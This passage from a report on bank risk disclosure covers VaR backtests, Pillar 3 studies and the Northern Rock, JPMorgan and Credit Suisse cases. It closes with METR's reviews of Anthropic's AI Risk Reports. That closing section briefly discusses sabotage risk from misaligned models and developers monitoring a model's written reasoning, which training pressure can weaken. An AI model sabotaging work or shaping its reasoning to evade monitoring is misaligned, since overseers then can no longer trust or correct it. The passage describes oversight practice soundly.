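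A crisis could also have damaged a bank's equity and its model at the same time, without any strategy on the bank's part. To address this, Begley and colleagues used the supervisors' thresholds. A bank with four exceptions in the past year is in the green zone and has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank with five is already in the amber zone and has less to lose from another. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it.

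This is suggestive, but exceptions cluster, so a bank with five may have a model that has not yet adjusted to market conditions. Begley and colleagues got similar results when they allowed for past exceptions. They also found that reported VaR responded less to recent market volatility when a bank's equity was low, as we would expect if the bank was choosing convenient assumptions.

In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova examined those assumptions directly, using hand-collected data. Reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data that a bank used, and banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. The choice of method may be the most useful lead for an outsider, who can see it before any loss occurs if the bank describes it. A change of method between two reports, like JPMorgan's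 in 2012, deserves particular attention.

### How soon a reader could have known

A careful analyst reviewing the banks' trading models at the end of 2006 would reasonably have concluded that they were cautious. At the average rate in the sample, a bank would have had about two exceptions in five years, compared with a normal 12 or 13. Within a year or so, the same models were producing too many exceptions. The daily test was working correctly, but five calm years contained almost no evidence about how the models would perform in a crisis.

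The analyst could have learned of the problem from the quarterly reports of 2007 and 2008, within weeks of the exceptions. By then the banks had lost the money, since every exception is a trading loss. Falling equity gave an earlier but noisy signal. When a bank's equity was furthest below its average, the chance of at least one exception in the following quarter was 29%, compared with 11% when equity was highest. Begley and colleagues calculated each bank's average over the whole period to 2013, which nobody could have known in 2007.

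For loans, the timing was reversed. A fall in RWA density appeared in the first annual report after the supervisor approved a model, sometimes well before the loans went bad, but it could also have reflected honest improvement. Evidence that optimism was the better explanation, such as the record of failed banks, took years to accumulate. Mariathasan and Merrouche published their first version in 2012, and Begley and colleagues finished a first draft in late 2014. Bruno and colleagues' study appeared in July 2026, twelve years after its data end.

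An investor in 2008 could still have drawn up a list of banks to question, starting with those that had little equity relative to total assets and whose density had dropped after a model change. The list would have included some honest banks with good models, so an investor who sold the bonds of every bank on it would have been acting on suspicion. Waiting for proof would probably have meant selling after the price had fallen.

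## Studies of market reactions and of changes in bank behaviour

Investors react to some of the figures banks publish, but the clearest evidence suggests they react to the headline capital ratio, which looks better when a bank's model understates risk. Banks that disclose more also tend to hold more capital, but a bank can do that without correcting such a model.

Most of this research tests only monitoring, the first of Bliss and Flannery's two steps, because prices are easy to observe. To show influence, the second step, a researcher also has to find out what a bank's managers did next and whether they did it because of the market.

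### Share prices when a report comes out

An event study tests whether news moved a share price. The researcher first estimates how the share normally moves with the market. Suppose a bank's shares usually rise by 1.2% when the market rises by 1%. If the market rises by 1% on the day of the bank's report and the shares rise by 3%, the abnormal return is 1.8%. The researcher then averages the abnormal returns over many reports and checks whether chance could explain the average.

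Most European banks released their Pillar 3 reports once a year, after their annual accounts, and share prices did not react. Australian banks released theirs every quarter, separately from the annual report, and their share prices rose when a report showed more capital and fell when it showed worse credit quality. Investors also reacted to a bank's total credit exposure, but not to changes in its risk-weighted assets (RWA).

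Australian reports were more frequent and also separate from the annual report, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. The lack of interest in RWA is also hard to interpret, since a fall can reflect safer loans or a new risk model. Shareholders may have thought the figure uninformative, or the reactions of those who took it as good news may have offset the reactions of those who didn't.

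The lack of a price reaction doesn't prove that a report was worthless. Investors may have learned the same facts from the accounts a few weeks earlier, when the price would have moved. They may have read the report and found nothing useful in it. Or nobody may have read it until an analyst did a month later, and the price may have moved then, too late to show up in a study of the days around publication.

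Some evidence suggests that few people read the reports, even in Australia. Banking Day's *More capital data needed in pillar 3 reports* describes research by Andrew Reynolds of Curtin University, who found the data uneven, sometimes unavailable and "by and large, poorly read". Some institutions were not reporting at all, and Reynolds thought the supervisor hadn't noticed. This is consistent with the share-price evidence, because a few active traders can move the price of a large listed bank, and much of the neglected data may have come from small banks and credit unions without traded shares.

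Averaging can also hide a reaction. If a set of reports pushes half the banks' shares up by 2% and the other half down by 2%, the average abnormal return is zero even though the reports were very informative. Small samples make reactions harder to detect. If a typical bank's abnormal return varies by about 2% from day to day for unrelated reasons, and the banks move independently, then with 50 reports an average reaction of less than about 0.55% would be hard to distinguish from chance.

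### Trading costs, forecasts and tone

Researchers can also look for slower effects, such as changes in the bid-ask spread, the gap between the price at which a dealer buys a bank's shares and the slightly higher price at which the dealer sells them. Dealers widen the spread when customers might know more than they do. *The Impact of Pillar 3 Disclosures on Asymmetric Information and Liquidity* covers the 54 largest banks in Australia, Canada, India, Singapore, South Africa and the United Kingdom. After Pillar 3 reporting began, spreads narrowed in every country except Singapore and South Africa. This is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison can't easily separate the effect of a new disclosure rule from the effects of other changes in those years.

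Huang, an economist at the World Bank and the University of Amsterdam, compared bank shares in 47 countries using an indicator of trading on private information. The indicator is based on how prices move after a burst of buying. The price tends to keep rising if the buyers were informed, as their information spreads, but tends to fall back if they just needed to trade. Banks that disclosed more had less trading on private information in their shares. Such trading was more common in countries with more powerful supervisors, which Huang found surprising and did not interpret as cause and effect.

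According to *Information effects of the Basel bank capital and risk pillar 3 disclosures*, Australian analysts' forecasts became more accurate after Pillar 3 reporting started, and the market reacted less to each forecast. Both results make sense if the reports gave everyone facts that only banks and regulators had known, since investors would then learn less from each forecast.

These studies suggest that Pillar 3 gave the market some new information, but none of them tests whether that information was about optimistic modelling. An analyst can forecast next year's profit quite well while accepting a probability of default (PD) that is half what it should be, especially in a good year, when few loans default.

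The written parts of Pillar 3 reports may be informative too. *Is Risk Disclosure in Banks' Pillar 3 Reporting Informative?* (d'Arcy, Dong and colleagues, 2024) scored the tone of European banks' reports from 2008 to 2021 using a banking-specific dictionary of positive and negative words. The sample was 462 pairs of reports, each pairing a bank's Pillar 3 report with its annual report for the same year. Across the whole sample, a more positive tone in the Pillar 3 report was only marginally associated with an improvement in the bank's capital adequacy. The link was clearer when the tone had become more optimistic, especially if the annual report had become more positive too. There was no such link for a more pessimistic tone.

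Checking whether a bank's words agree with its capital ratio is a weak test for an outsider worried about optimism. A bank that lowers its estimated probabilities of default will report a better capital ratio and may well describe its position more positively, so the words and the ratio would agree even if both were wrong.

### Credit spreads and the Swedish mortgage floor

Creditors have more reason than shareholders to worry about a bank's failure. A credit default swap (CDS) is in effect insurance on a bank's debt. The buyer pays a yearly premium, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the bank defaults. A rising spread means investors see more risk, and it usually makes new borrowing more expensive for the bank.

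Witte (2024), in *Capital requirements in Pillar 1 or Pillar 2*, studied spreads on the debt of 21 large European banks from 2014 to 2019. For each additional percentage point in a bank's capital ratio, spreads were about 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) lower on ordinary senior debt and about 9 lower on subordinated debt, which takes losses before senior debt. The effect seems to have been larger in earlier years, when banks had less capital. Witte cites Babihuga and Spaltro's estimate of 26 basis points for 2001 to 2012.

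The leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, did not help to explain senior spreads in this sample. Creditors apparently priced the risk-weighted capital ratio instead, although a bank's risk model can make that ratio look better and can't do the same for the leverage ratio. Investors don't always overlook the leverage ratio, however. Witte also cites research by Gambacorta and Shin in which banks with more equity relative to total assets borrowed more cheaply.

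A rule change in Sweden gives a much better test. Swedish banks' models gave mortgages risk weights of about 5%, compared with 35% under the standardised approach, because few borrowers had defaulted since a banking crisis in the early 1990s. The Swedish supervisor thought this too low, so it set a floor of 15% in 2013 and raised it to 25% a year later. At the 8% minimum capital ratio, a bank needs 0.4 of capital for every 100 of mortgages with a risk weight of 5%, and 2 with a weight of 25%.

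The supervisor first applied the floor under Pillar 2, as extra capital that each bank had to hold, so the banks' published RWA and capital ratios didn't change. In October 2018 Nordea, one of the affected banks, moved its headquarters to Finland and came under the supervision of the European Central Bank, whose method for setting Pillar 2 requirements couldn't accommodate the Swedish charge. To keep the floor working across the border, the Swedish supervisor moved it into the calculation of RWA and cut the Pillar 2 charge to match.

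Sweden's four largest affected banks had the same loans as before, and about the same capital and total capital requirement. But their risk-weighted assets had risen, so their capital ratios fell by about five percentage points on average, from 21.5%. If investors had been pricing the risk of default itself, spreads should not have moved.

| Change in CDS spread, in basis points | Senior debt | Subordinated debt |
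|---|---|---|
| First quarter after the change | 9 | 25 |
| Over five quarters | 8 | 36 |
| Average spread over those five quarters | 36 | 114 |

The supervisor had explained the change beforehand. It had also published each bank's Pillar 2 charges every quarter since 2014, broken down by type of risk. Investors therefore had access to the information they needed to disregard the drop, but the spreads still hadn't fully recovered a year later.

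With only four affected banks, anything else that hit them at the time could distort the result. A money-laundering scandal centred on Danske Bank was hurting several European banks in the same period, and Witte ran separate tests to allow for it. The senior-debt estimates are also shaky, since they were statistically significant over only three of the five time spans tested, compared with all five for subordinated debt. Senior spreads rose by less than the 15 or so basis points that the usual link with capital ratios would imply, so some investors may have understood the change.

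Witte suggests that investors rely on capital ratios because data providers supply them in a convenient form, while Pillar 2 requirements differ between countries and take more work to interpret. If so, investors may rely on a published figure because it is convenient, even when it is unreliable. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, whom Witte quotes, complained in 2011 that capital ratios had become "too complex to verify, too error-prone to be reliably robust", but investors seem to have used them anyway. Benli (2015), in *Basel's Forgotten Pillar*, makes a similar complaint about credit ratings, which many investors treated as a substitute for their own research before the crisis.

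The Swedish case involved an increase in RWA with no increase in risk. If creditors react the same way to a decrease, they will reward a bank for an optimistic model. The bank in the earlier example raised its capital ratio from 8.7% to 11.5% by halving its PD estimates. At 4 basis points for each percentage point of capital ratio, the spread on its senior debt would fall by about 11 basis points, saving it 11 million a year on 10 billion of bonds. The market discipline described by the Basel Committee would instead have made the bank's debt more expensive.

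### When the supervisor's judgement is public

Investors may find a supervisor's assessment easier to use than the bank's own figures. In the euro area, a bank that the supervisor considers riskier gets a higher Pillar 2 requirement. Until 2020, only about 69% of the large banks published their requirement. Beyer and Dautović (2025), in *Bank transparency and market efficiency*, used this difference in disclosure to study 118 banks. They measured the cost of funding as yearly interest payments divided by total liabilities.

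Banks that published their capital requirement paid about 0.15 percentage points less for funding, a saving equal to 11.5% of the average cost. Publication reduced funding costs for banks with a requirement below about 2.4% of risk-weighted assets but raised them for banks above about 4.1%, with no clear effect in between. Among banks that kept their requirement private, those that the supervisor considered riskier paid slightly less than the others. This is close to what disclosure theory predicts when lenders can't tell banks apart.

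The size of the effect is harder to believe. Interest on total liabilities includes interest on deposits and old bonds, so it should change slowly, yet the estimate implies that a bank with 100 billion of liabilities would save 150 million a year by publishing one number. Beyer and Dautović also give two figures, 31% and 54%, for the benefit to the safest quarter of banks. The banks weren't a random sample, since those with listed shares had to publish under market-abuse rules while others could choose. Beyer and Dautović did check that the two groups had similar requirements and finances, so the finding that disclosure helped lenders to rank banks seems more reliable than the exact size of the effect.

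In a stress test, the supervisor applies the same recession to every bank. This makes the results easier to compare and removes one source of discretion, but not the others. Dexia still looked safe in the European test of July 2011, partly because a common scenario can't correct a risk weight of zero for risky government bonds.

### Whether banks that disclose more hold more capital

The earliest attempts to measure influence looked at how managers reacted to market prices. Bliss and Flannery found no evidence that American banks adjusted their balance sheets after their bond spreads changed. Covitz, Hancock and Kwast found that banks issued less subordinated debt when its yields rose. Issuing less lets a bank avoid the lenders who charge it for risk, but may not reduce the risk itself.

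Nier and Baumann (2003), in *Market Discipline, Disclosure and Moral Hazard in Banking*, cite both results and argue for a different test. If market discipline makes banks careful from the start, their spreads may never rise. Nier and Baumann therefore asked whether banks more exposed to market discipline held more capital, using data on 729 listed banks in 32 countries from 1993 to 2000.

Nier and Baumann scored each bank from 0 to 1 according to how many of 18 categories of risk information appeared in its accounts. A bank about to sell new shares may publish more to attract buyers, so disclosure and capital could be correlated even if disclosure did not lead banks to hold more capital. To reduce that problem, they replaced each bank's actual score with one predicted from its country, the year and basic facts such as its size and profitability. They also adjusted for several measures of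 the bank's risk.

| Difference between banks | Difference in capital ratio, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All 18 categories of risk information, compared with none | +2.5 |
| All deposits from other banks (uninsured), compared with none | +5.6 |
| Government rescue very likely, compared with unlikely | −2.1 |
| Rated by a major agency, compared with unrated | +0.6 |

The average capital ratio was about 10.5%. Few banks differ by the full range of the disclosure score, so it is more realistic to compare two banks that differ by five categories. The bank that discloses more would have a capital ratio about 0.7 percentage points higher. This difference is modest but useful, and is about the same as the increase in the average bank's reported ratio after a switch to internal models in Mariathasan and Merrouche's study.

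The capital in this study is also real, because Nier and Baumann compared equity with the bank's other liabilities, without any risk weights.

The result became much less stable when Nier and Baumann divided the sample. Among 66 banks that a government would very probably rescue, those that disclosed more held less capital. Among 102 banks less likely to be rescued, those that disclosed more held more capital, although that estimate was only weakly significant. This fits the theory that government guarantees weaken market discipline. But when they separated the banks with high risk and little capital from all the others, banks that disclosed more held more capital in the first group and less in the second. They thought the second result might reflect the large number of American banks in that group. Because the effect changes direction between groups, it is a poor basis for predicting what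 a new disclosure rule would do.

The period also ended before Pillar 3 existed. The score records only whether a bank published something about, say, its credit risk, so a badly underestimated figure would score as highly as an accurate one.

### One rule, two enforcers

From 2007, the accounting standard IFRS 7 required banks using international accounting rules to disclose their financial risks. Pillar 3 took effect for most European banks a year later and required much of the same information. Securities regulators generally enforced IFRS 7, while bank supervisors enforced Pillar 3. *A Tale of Two Supervisors* (Bischof, Daske and colleagues, 2022) used the gap in timing to separate the effect of a rule from the effect of the agency enforcing it.

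Banks substantially increased their risk disclosures when Pillar 3 took effect, even where IFRS 7 already required the same items. Many banks had therefore apparently not fully complied with the accounting rule for at least a year. The increase was larger where the central bank supervised the banks and where the supervisor had more resources. An earlier version of the study, *A tale of two regulators* (Bischof, Daske and colleagues, 2016), found that the increase was also larger at banks whose risk of distress was likely to attract the supervisor's attention.

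The shares of these banks became easier to trade, but only after Pillar 3 took effect. Since the wording of the requirements had hardly changed, the benefit probably came from supervisors checking compliance. However, investors in the 2008 financial crisis wanted much more information about banks' risks and might have pressured banks into disclosing it anyway. Bischof and colleagues found that banks under more market pressure complied better, but a general rise in demand for information doesn't easily explain why banks' responses depended on who supervised them.

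Better disclosure may also have reduced risk. According to d'Arcy and colleagues, Lobo and others found in 2024 that banks took significantly less risk after adopting IFRS 7, particularly where regulators enforced accounting rules more strictly. Banks everywhere became more cautious after 2008, so the difference between countries with strict and lax enforcement is more persuasive than the overall drop in risk-taking.

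Publication can also change supervisors' behaviour. *Observing Enforcement* examines what happened after American bank regulators had to publish their enforcement orders. The regulators issued more orders, stepped in sooner and relied more on publicly visible signals. The change was greater in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that the regulators were worried about their public image. The orders also became longer, with more standard wording. The savings and loan crisis overlapped with the new rule and could explain some of the extra activity, but it would not obviously explain the link with newspapers.

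This is good evidence for Goldstein and Sapra's argument that publication restrains the supervisor. It also suggests that disclosure might help against an optimistic model even if no investor reads the template, because a supervisor who knows that a bank's poor record of predicting defaults will become public has a reason to deal with it before it does.

### Whether any bank corrected a model

These studies measure prices, trading costs, capital, general risk-taking and the amount of information published. None shows that disclosure made a bank correct an optimistic model. To detect such a correction, a researcher would need a bank's estimates from before and after publication and the defaults that followed. Behn and colleagues had estimates and defaults for German banks, but they studied the effect of capital rules, not of publication.

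Market pressure could even make models worse. Suppose investors want the bank in the earlier example, with 8 of capital and RWA of 92, to raise its capital ratio from 8.7% to 10%. It can raise about 1.2 of new capital, which dilutes its shareholders, or lower its estimated PD from 1% to about 0.7%, which cuts RWA to about 80 at almost no cost. Its supervisor might refuse the lower PD, but investors who watch only the ratio would be equally satisfied either way. Studies by Behn and colleagues and by Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs.

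Published backtests would allow a better study. Template CR9 shows which banks' PDs have been too low, and countries have introduced the Basel templates at different times. A researcher with supervisory data could compare how quickly banks with equally poor forecasting records raised their PDs in two countries, only one of which had begun requiring banks to publish those records. Supervisors in both countries would know about the errors, so a faster correction in the country with publication would be evidence that publication itself made a difference.

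## Northern Rock, JPMorgan and Credit Suisse: what disclosure showed before the losses

Official inquiries into individual banks can show who read a particular figure, how they interpreted it and what the bank did next, which studies of many banks can't. Northern Rock's published risk figures in 2007 left out the risk that brought it down. JPMorgan changed its risk model in 2012 without telling investors. At Credit Suisse, investors and depositors saw trouble well before March 2023, but the bank's capital ratio still looked healthy.

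### Northern Rock, 2007

Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, grew its assets from £17.4 billion in June 1998 to £113.5 billion in June 2007, according to *Reflections on Northern Rock* (Shin, 2009). Over the same period, deposits from the public fell from 60% of its liabilities to 23%. The bank raised most of the rest by selling bonds backed by its mortgages and by borrowing from financial institutions, often for only a few months at a time.

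| Date in 2007 | Event | Public at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| End of March | The bank reports a capital ratio of 9.74%, which is below its own requirement | The ratio, but not the breach |
| 27 June | It warns that rising borrowing costs will reduce its profits | Yes |
| 29 June | The supervisor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), approves its internal models | From 25 July |
| 25 July | It reports a 44% fall in risk-weighted assets (RWA) and raises its dividend by 30% | Yes |
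| 9 August | Short-term funding markets freeze | Yes |
| 13 August | Its managers tell the FSA that it is having trouble funding itself | No |
| 14 September | The Bank of England announces emergency support, and depositors start to queue | Yes |
| 17 September | The government guarantees the deposits | Yes |

The March breach became public a year later, when the FSA published a review of its own supervision. The Irish Times reported that the bank had closed the gap in June by selling £833 million of commercial mortgages and issuing £328 million of subordinated debt. The 9.74% ratio was above the public 8% minimum, so the bank must have breached a higher requirement that the supervisor had set privately. Investors couldn't have detected the breach from the ratio alone, and Property Week noted that the bank did not tell its shareholders.

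Northern Rock disclosed the effect of its change of models. Its July 2007 results, quoted in Not a Sheep Maybe Goat's blog post *Northern Rock* (December 2007), gave risk-weighted assets of £33.9 billion under the old rules and £18.9 billion under the new ones. The risk weight on the bank's home loans fell to the "mid-teens". At 15%, a £100 loan requires £1.20 of capital, compared with £4 at the old weight of 50%. The bank expected to have surplus capital for three or four years. It planned to return £300 million to £400 million to shareholders and to issue less subordinated debt than it had intended.

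But the same accounts also showed that the bank had little equity for its size. Shin calculates that its assets were 58 times its common equity, so shareholders' money covered only 1.7% of them. That equity, about £1.95 billion, equalled 5.8% of RWA under the old rules and 10.3% under the new ones.

The run came before defaults could test the mortgage models, so it is hard to say whether the models were optimistic. Shin points out that the bank had almost no subprime loans and that its lending showed no outward signs of serious deterioration. But its published mortgage arrears figures left out some loans. In 2010 the FSA fined two former executives for the misreporting and found that including those loans would have raised the published arrears rate by more than half.

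Shareholders reacted first. *Did the Market Signal Impending Problems at Northern Rock?* (Hamalainen, Pop and colleagues, 2008) compared the bank with eight other British banks. Northern Rock's shares had been slipping since February, but they clearly diverged from the other banks' shares only after its profit warning of 27 June. In that warning, the bank explained that the interest it paid followed market rates, while the interest it earned followed the Bank of England's rate. The gap between those rates was widening.

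Creditors reacted later, even though they are supposed to be the more cautious monitors. The spreads on Northern Rock's shorter-dated subordinated debt narrowed until the warning and widened sharply only in August. Trading in credit default swaps on mortgage banks dried up for part of the summer. A supervisor who relied on debt prices would have had about a month's notice, and by then the bank was already in daily contact with the FSA.

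Four weeks after the profit warning, the bank announced the higher dividend, citing its supervisor's approval of the models as justification. It did not respond to the fall in its share price by making its funding safer. It cancelled the dividend in September before paying it, so the dividend did not reduce its capital, but the announcement still shows that the managers acted on the supervisor's approval rather than the share price. The Financial Times, in a comment the blog quotes, warned about the reliance on wholesale funding but thought the shares were reasonably priced and the longer-term prospects much better.

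The FSA was badly placed to notice what shareholders had noticed. Its internal review, quoted by Hamalainen and colleagues, found that none of the supervisory teams it examined thought it was their job to identify banks with unusual business models. Staff collected simple data on bank results and share prices, but supervisors made little use of them, and the FSA cut the resources for this work in February 2007.

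### The run that nobody filmed

The most damaging withdrawals from Northern Rock had begun before depositors queued in September 2007. Institutions that had made short-term loans to the bank declined to renew them. Over the second half of the year, the part of its funding that included these loans fell from £26.7 billion to £11.5 billion. By the end of the year, Northern Rock owed the Bank of England £28.5 billion.

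Shin argues that many of the lenders were following their own risk limits rather than judging Northern Rock, as market discipline would require. When markets became more volatile, those limits forced them to lend less to everybody. If lenders want borrowers to put up 2% of the value of an asset from their own money, a borrower can hold assets worth 50 times its equity. If lenders raise that share to 4%, the maximum falls to 25 times, and the borrower must double its equity or sell half its assets. Northern Rock could do neither quickly, because its assets were long-term mortgages.

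If Shin is right, neither a better mortgage model nor fuller disclosure of the existing one would have kept those lenders. Lower leverage and longer-term borrowing would have helped, but the bank would have had to arrange them before August.

Ordinary depositors had a small stake in the bank's safety. Insurance covered their first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so someone with £35,000 in the bank could lose £3,300. This partial cover was meant to encourage depositors to watch their banks. Paul Hamalainen interviewed people in the queues for his chapter of Bruni and Llewellyn's *The Failure of Northern Rock* (2009). He reports that they had chosen the bank for its high interest rates, had not thought of those rates as payment for risk, and were unwilling to lose a penny. Partial insurance gave them a reason to join the run, but little reason to read the bank's disclosures.

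British banks did not yet have to publish Pillar 3 reports. Hamalainen doubts that the reports would have helped much, because the rules required nothing new on liquidity risk and European banks had to publish only once a year. Northern Rock's main weakness was also visible without them, since its annual reports described its wholesale borrowing and anyone could calculate how small its deposit base had become.

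The Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, from a House of Commons inquiry in January 2008, put the main blame on Northern Rock's directors and their "reckless business model". It also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty. Neither finding depends on the risk weights being wrong. Even if the capital figures were accurate about mortgage losses, investors could have learned almost nothing from them about whether the bank could renew its own borrowing.

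### JPMorgan, 2012

JPMorgan's chief investment office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its London portfolios, which traded credit derivatives, grew from a net size of $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March 2012. The main public account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' staff report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

In January, as the positions grew, the office's value at risk (VaR) went over its limit. The bank temporarily raised the limit instead of reducing the positions, and late that month it brought in a new VaR model. The new model cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million overnight, which put it back within the limit.

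On 6 April, news stories described a London trader whose positions were so large that other traders called him the "whale". A week later JPMorgan published its first-quarter results, which gave the office's average VaR as $67 million and did not mention the new model. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, dismissed the press coverage as a "tempest in a teapot".

On 10 May the bank announced a trading loss of $2 billion. In the quarterly report it filed that day, it went back to the old model and restated the average VaR as $129 million. The shares fell by about 9% the next day, and the loss eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

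The April results would have misled an analyst who read them carefully more than one who ignored them. They put the office's average VaR at $67 million, close to the previous quarter's $69 million, so little appeared to have changed. Measured with the same model in both quarters, average VaR had risen by almost 90%.

Reported VaR depends on both the bank's positions and the model that measures their risk. If the positions become twice as risky and a new model reports half as much risk for any given position, the published figure stays the same. Readers can usually tolerate a model that is always 30% too low, because an increase in risk will still raise the figure. But if the bank changes the model without announcing it, they can no longer tell from the figure whether risk has risen.

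A bank can fix this with little effort by giving the date of the change and publishing figures from both models for at least one overlapping period, as Northern Rock did with its RWA. JPMorgan had the old model's figures, since it was able to restate the whole quarter in May. The template for changes in RWA requires something similar for credit models, and a change log could provide the same kind of information for AI risk assessments.

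A backtest, which compares VaR with daily results, would have been the next check. JPMorgan published VaR at the 95% level, a loss it should exceed on one day in 20. If daily results follow a normal distribution, halving an accurate VaR raises that to about one day in five, or 13 days in a quarter instead of three. Outsiders could have noticed the difference quickly if the bank had published daily results for the office alone. But a backtest is reliable only if those results are accurate. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, an article on the Senate inquiry, describes managers pressing traders to understate losses by some $660 million over several months.

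JPMorgan's regulator knew more than investors did, but this private disclosure also failed, because nobody paid attention to it. The bank sent the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency reports showing that its investment office had broken its risk limits hundreds of times. At a Senate hearing, an official from the agency agreed that the new risk measurements should have been a red flag. The agency's staff had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier.

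People still disagree about how deliberate the model change was. The bank's own review, published in January 2013, found a spreadsheet error: a formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look less volatile than they were. Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013) argued that the bank had always known the model would let the office take bigger risks. Both could be partly true. An office that is over its limit has little reason to look for mistakes in a model that brings it back under, but it would probably be quick to catch an error that overstated its risk.

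JPMorgan's investors had a stake and the means to act, and they acted within a day of learning about the loss. In April, however, they had no informative figure. Having one might not have saved the bank much money, because the portfolio was already huge and hard to sell. An honest figure would at least have made it harder for the chief executive to dismiss the story.

### Credit Suisse, 2023

Credit Suisse, by contrast, showed many warning signs. In March 2021 the bank had to freeze about $10 billion of funds linked to the finance firm Greensill, and the collapse of Archegos, an American investment firm, cost it about $5.5 billion. Its share price fell for most of the next two years. By October 2022, insurance against its default cost more than at any time since the 2008 crisis, and rumours about its health were spreading on social media.

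That month the bank announced a new strategy and plans to raise 4 billion Swiss francs of capital. Its customers were already leaving, and deposits fell by 138 billion francs, or about 37%, in the last quarter of 2022. When the bank published its results in February 2023, its shares dropped by almost 15% in a day.

By contrast, the bank's highest-quality capital rose from 12.6% of risk-weighted assets in September to 14.1% in December, helped by the new shares. The bank reported equity of about 45 billion francs, but its stock market value was roughly a quarter of that.

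On 14 March Credit Suisse published its delayed annual report and admitted material weaknesses in its financial reporting controls. The next day its largest shareholder ruled out investing more money, and the shares fell by as much as 30%. That evening the central bank and FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, announced that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later the authorities arranged its sale to UBS for 3 billion francs, and FINMA ordered it to write off about 16 billion francs of bonds designed to absorb losses.

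As far as anyone has shown, FINMA's statement was correct, but it did not stop the run. A capital ratio doesn't measure how many customers are about to leave. The ratio for the whole group may also have made the parent company look stronger than it was. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2024 that FINMA had granted the parent company capital relief since 2017, and that without this relief the company could hardly have met its requirements by 2022.

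Monitoring worked at Credit Suisse, since investors noticed the problems at least two years before the rescue, but they did not have the influence over the bank that the theory predicts. In its December 2023 report on the crisis, FINMA said the bank had repeatedly announced new strategies without carrying them out. Variable pay, which the Basel Committee had identified in 1998 as a weak link, had stayed high even in years of heavy losses.

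FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, carried out 108 on-site reviews at Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022 and identified 382 points that needed action, 113 of which it rated as high or critical risk. Most of these findings stayed private. FINMA has since asked for the power to fine banks and to publish its enforcement actions routinely. Publishing them would give investors more useful information than another disclosed ratio would.

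Credit Suisse's wealthy clients had the most influence over the bank but no interest in reforming it. A client who moved 10 million francs to a competitor protected the money that same day, while one who stayed to press for better risk controls would have carried the whole risk for a small share of the benefit. Each departure left the bank with less income and cash, which gave the next client more reason to leave. Credit Suisse was right to publish its outflows, but doing so probably sped them up.

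Managers have time to change course when funding costs rise slowly, but a run leaves them only a few days to arrange emergency loans or find a buyer. Investors had been slowly raising Credit Suisse's funding costs for two years, and depositors had lost patience by the time the bank responded seriously.

### What an inquiry never sees

These three cases were chosen because they ended badly, so they can show how disclosure fails but not how often. Cases where disclosure worked are harder to find, because parliaments don't investigate banks that stay out of trouble. If an analyst had asked a bank in 2006 why its default estimates were lower than its competitors', and the bank had quietly raised them, there would have been no hearing and perhaps no record outside the bank.

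Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. In early 2007, the swap market rated Northern Rock among the riskier British banks, but it rated Bradford & Bingley and Standard Chartered about as risky. The government nationalised Bradford & Bingley the following year, while Standard Chartered came through the crisis without a state rescue.

Suppose two banks in a hundred will fail, and a warning sign appears at 80% of the failing banks and 10% of the sound ones. On average, the sign will flag about eleven banks, of which fewer than two will fail. An investor who sold the bonds of all eleven would be wrong about most of them. Investigators who later examine one of the two failed banks find the sign in its files and ask why everyone ignored it.

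## What reviewers with inside access found in published AI risk assessments

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has repeatedly compared what the developer Anthropic published about its models' risks with evidence it kept private. METR mostly agreed that the risks were low. But in May 2026 it judged the argument for one of Anthropic's conclusions inadequate, and in November it reported that Anthropic's private figures on how much AI was speeding up its research were less reassuring than the public wording.

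In these reviews, METR had inside access similar to that of Behn and colleagues, who could check German banks' estimates against loan records that investors never saw. METR also didn't have to wait for a collapse, whereas the inquiries into Northern Rock and Credit Suisse came only after one.

### What developers publish

Most leading developers release a system card or model card with each major model that describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. OpenAI reports on severe risks mainly in these cards, while Google DeepMind also publishes separate reports under its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports, which cover its models over several months, including some that only its staff use.

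Anthropic began with a pilot in October 2025, to practise for duties it might later have under its own safety policy. It published a full Risk Report in February 2026 and another on 14 August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, makes eight claims about misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It also includes a list of limitations and a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model. A list near the front gives the changes since February, including a new threshold for automated AI research. The new threshold makes the two reports harder to compare, but readers know about it, whereas JPMorgan's investors didn't know about the bank's new risk model in April 2012.

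Anthropic rated four kinds of risk in August 2026. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger at ai.rud.is reported that two ratings had worsened since February but none was above "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was impressed that Anthropic had volunteered so much alarming information in 186 pages, provided the company wasn't silently leaving out the worst of it. A reviewer with inside access can sometimes check for such omissions, which readers of the public text can't do.

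### The first review, October 2025

Anthropic's pilot report covered sabotage, which the company defined as misaligned actions by an AI system that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

In August, METR received a draft that included the passages Anthropic planned to remove, along with an internal critique and some test data. It then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its judgment would depend on. One concerned the reasoning that AI models write out before they answer. Developers read this reasoning for signs of trouble, but it is weaker evidence if training has put pressure on what the model writes there.

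Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company. The mistake seems to have been unintentional, but it would probably have stayed in the published report if METR hadn't asked.

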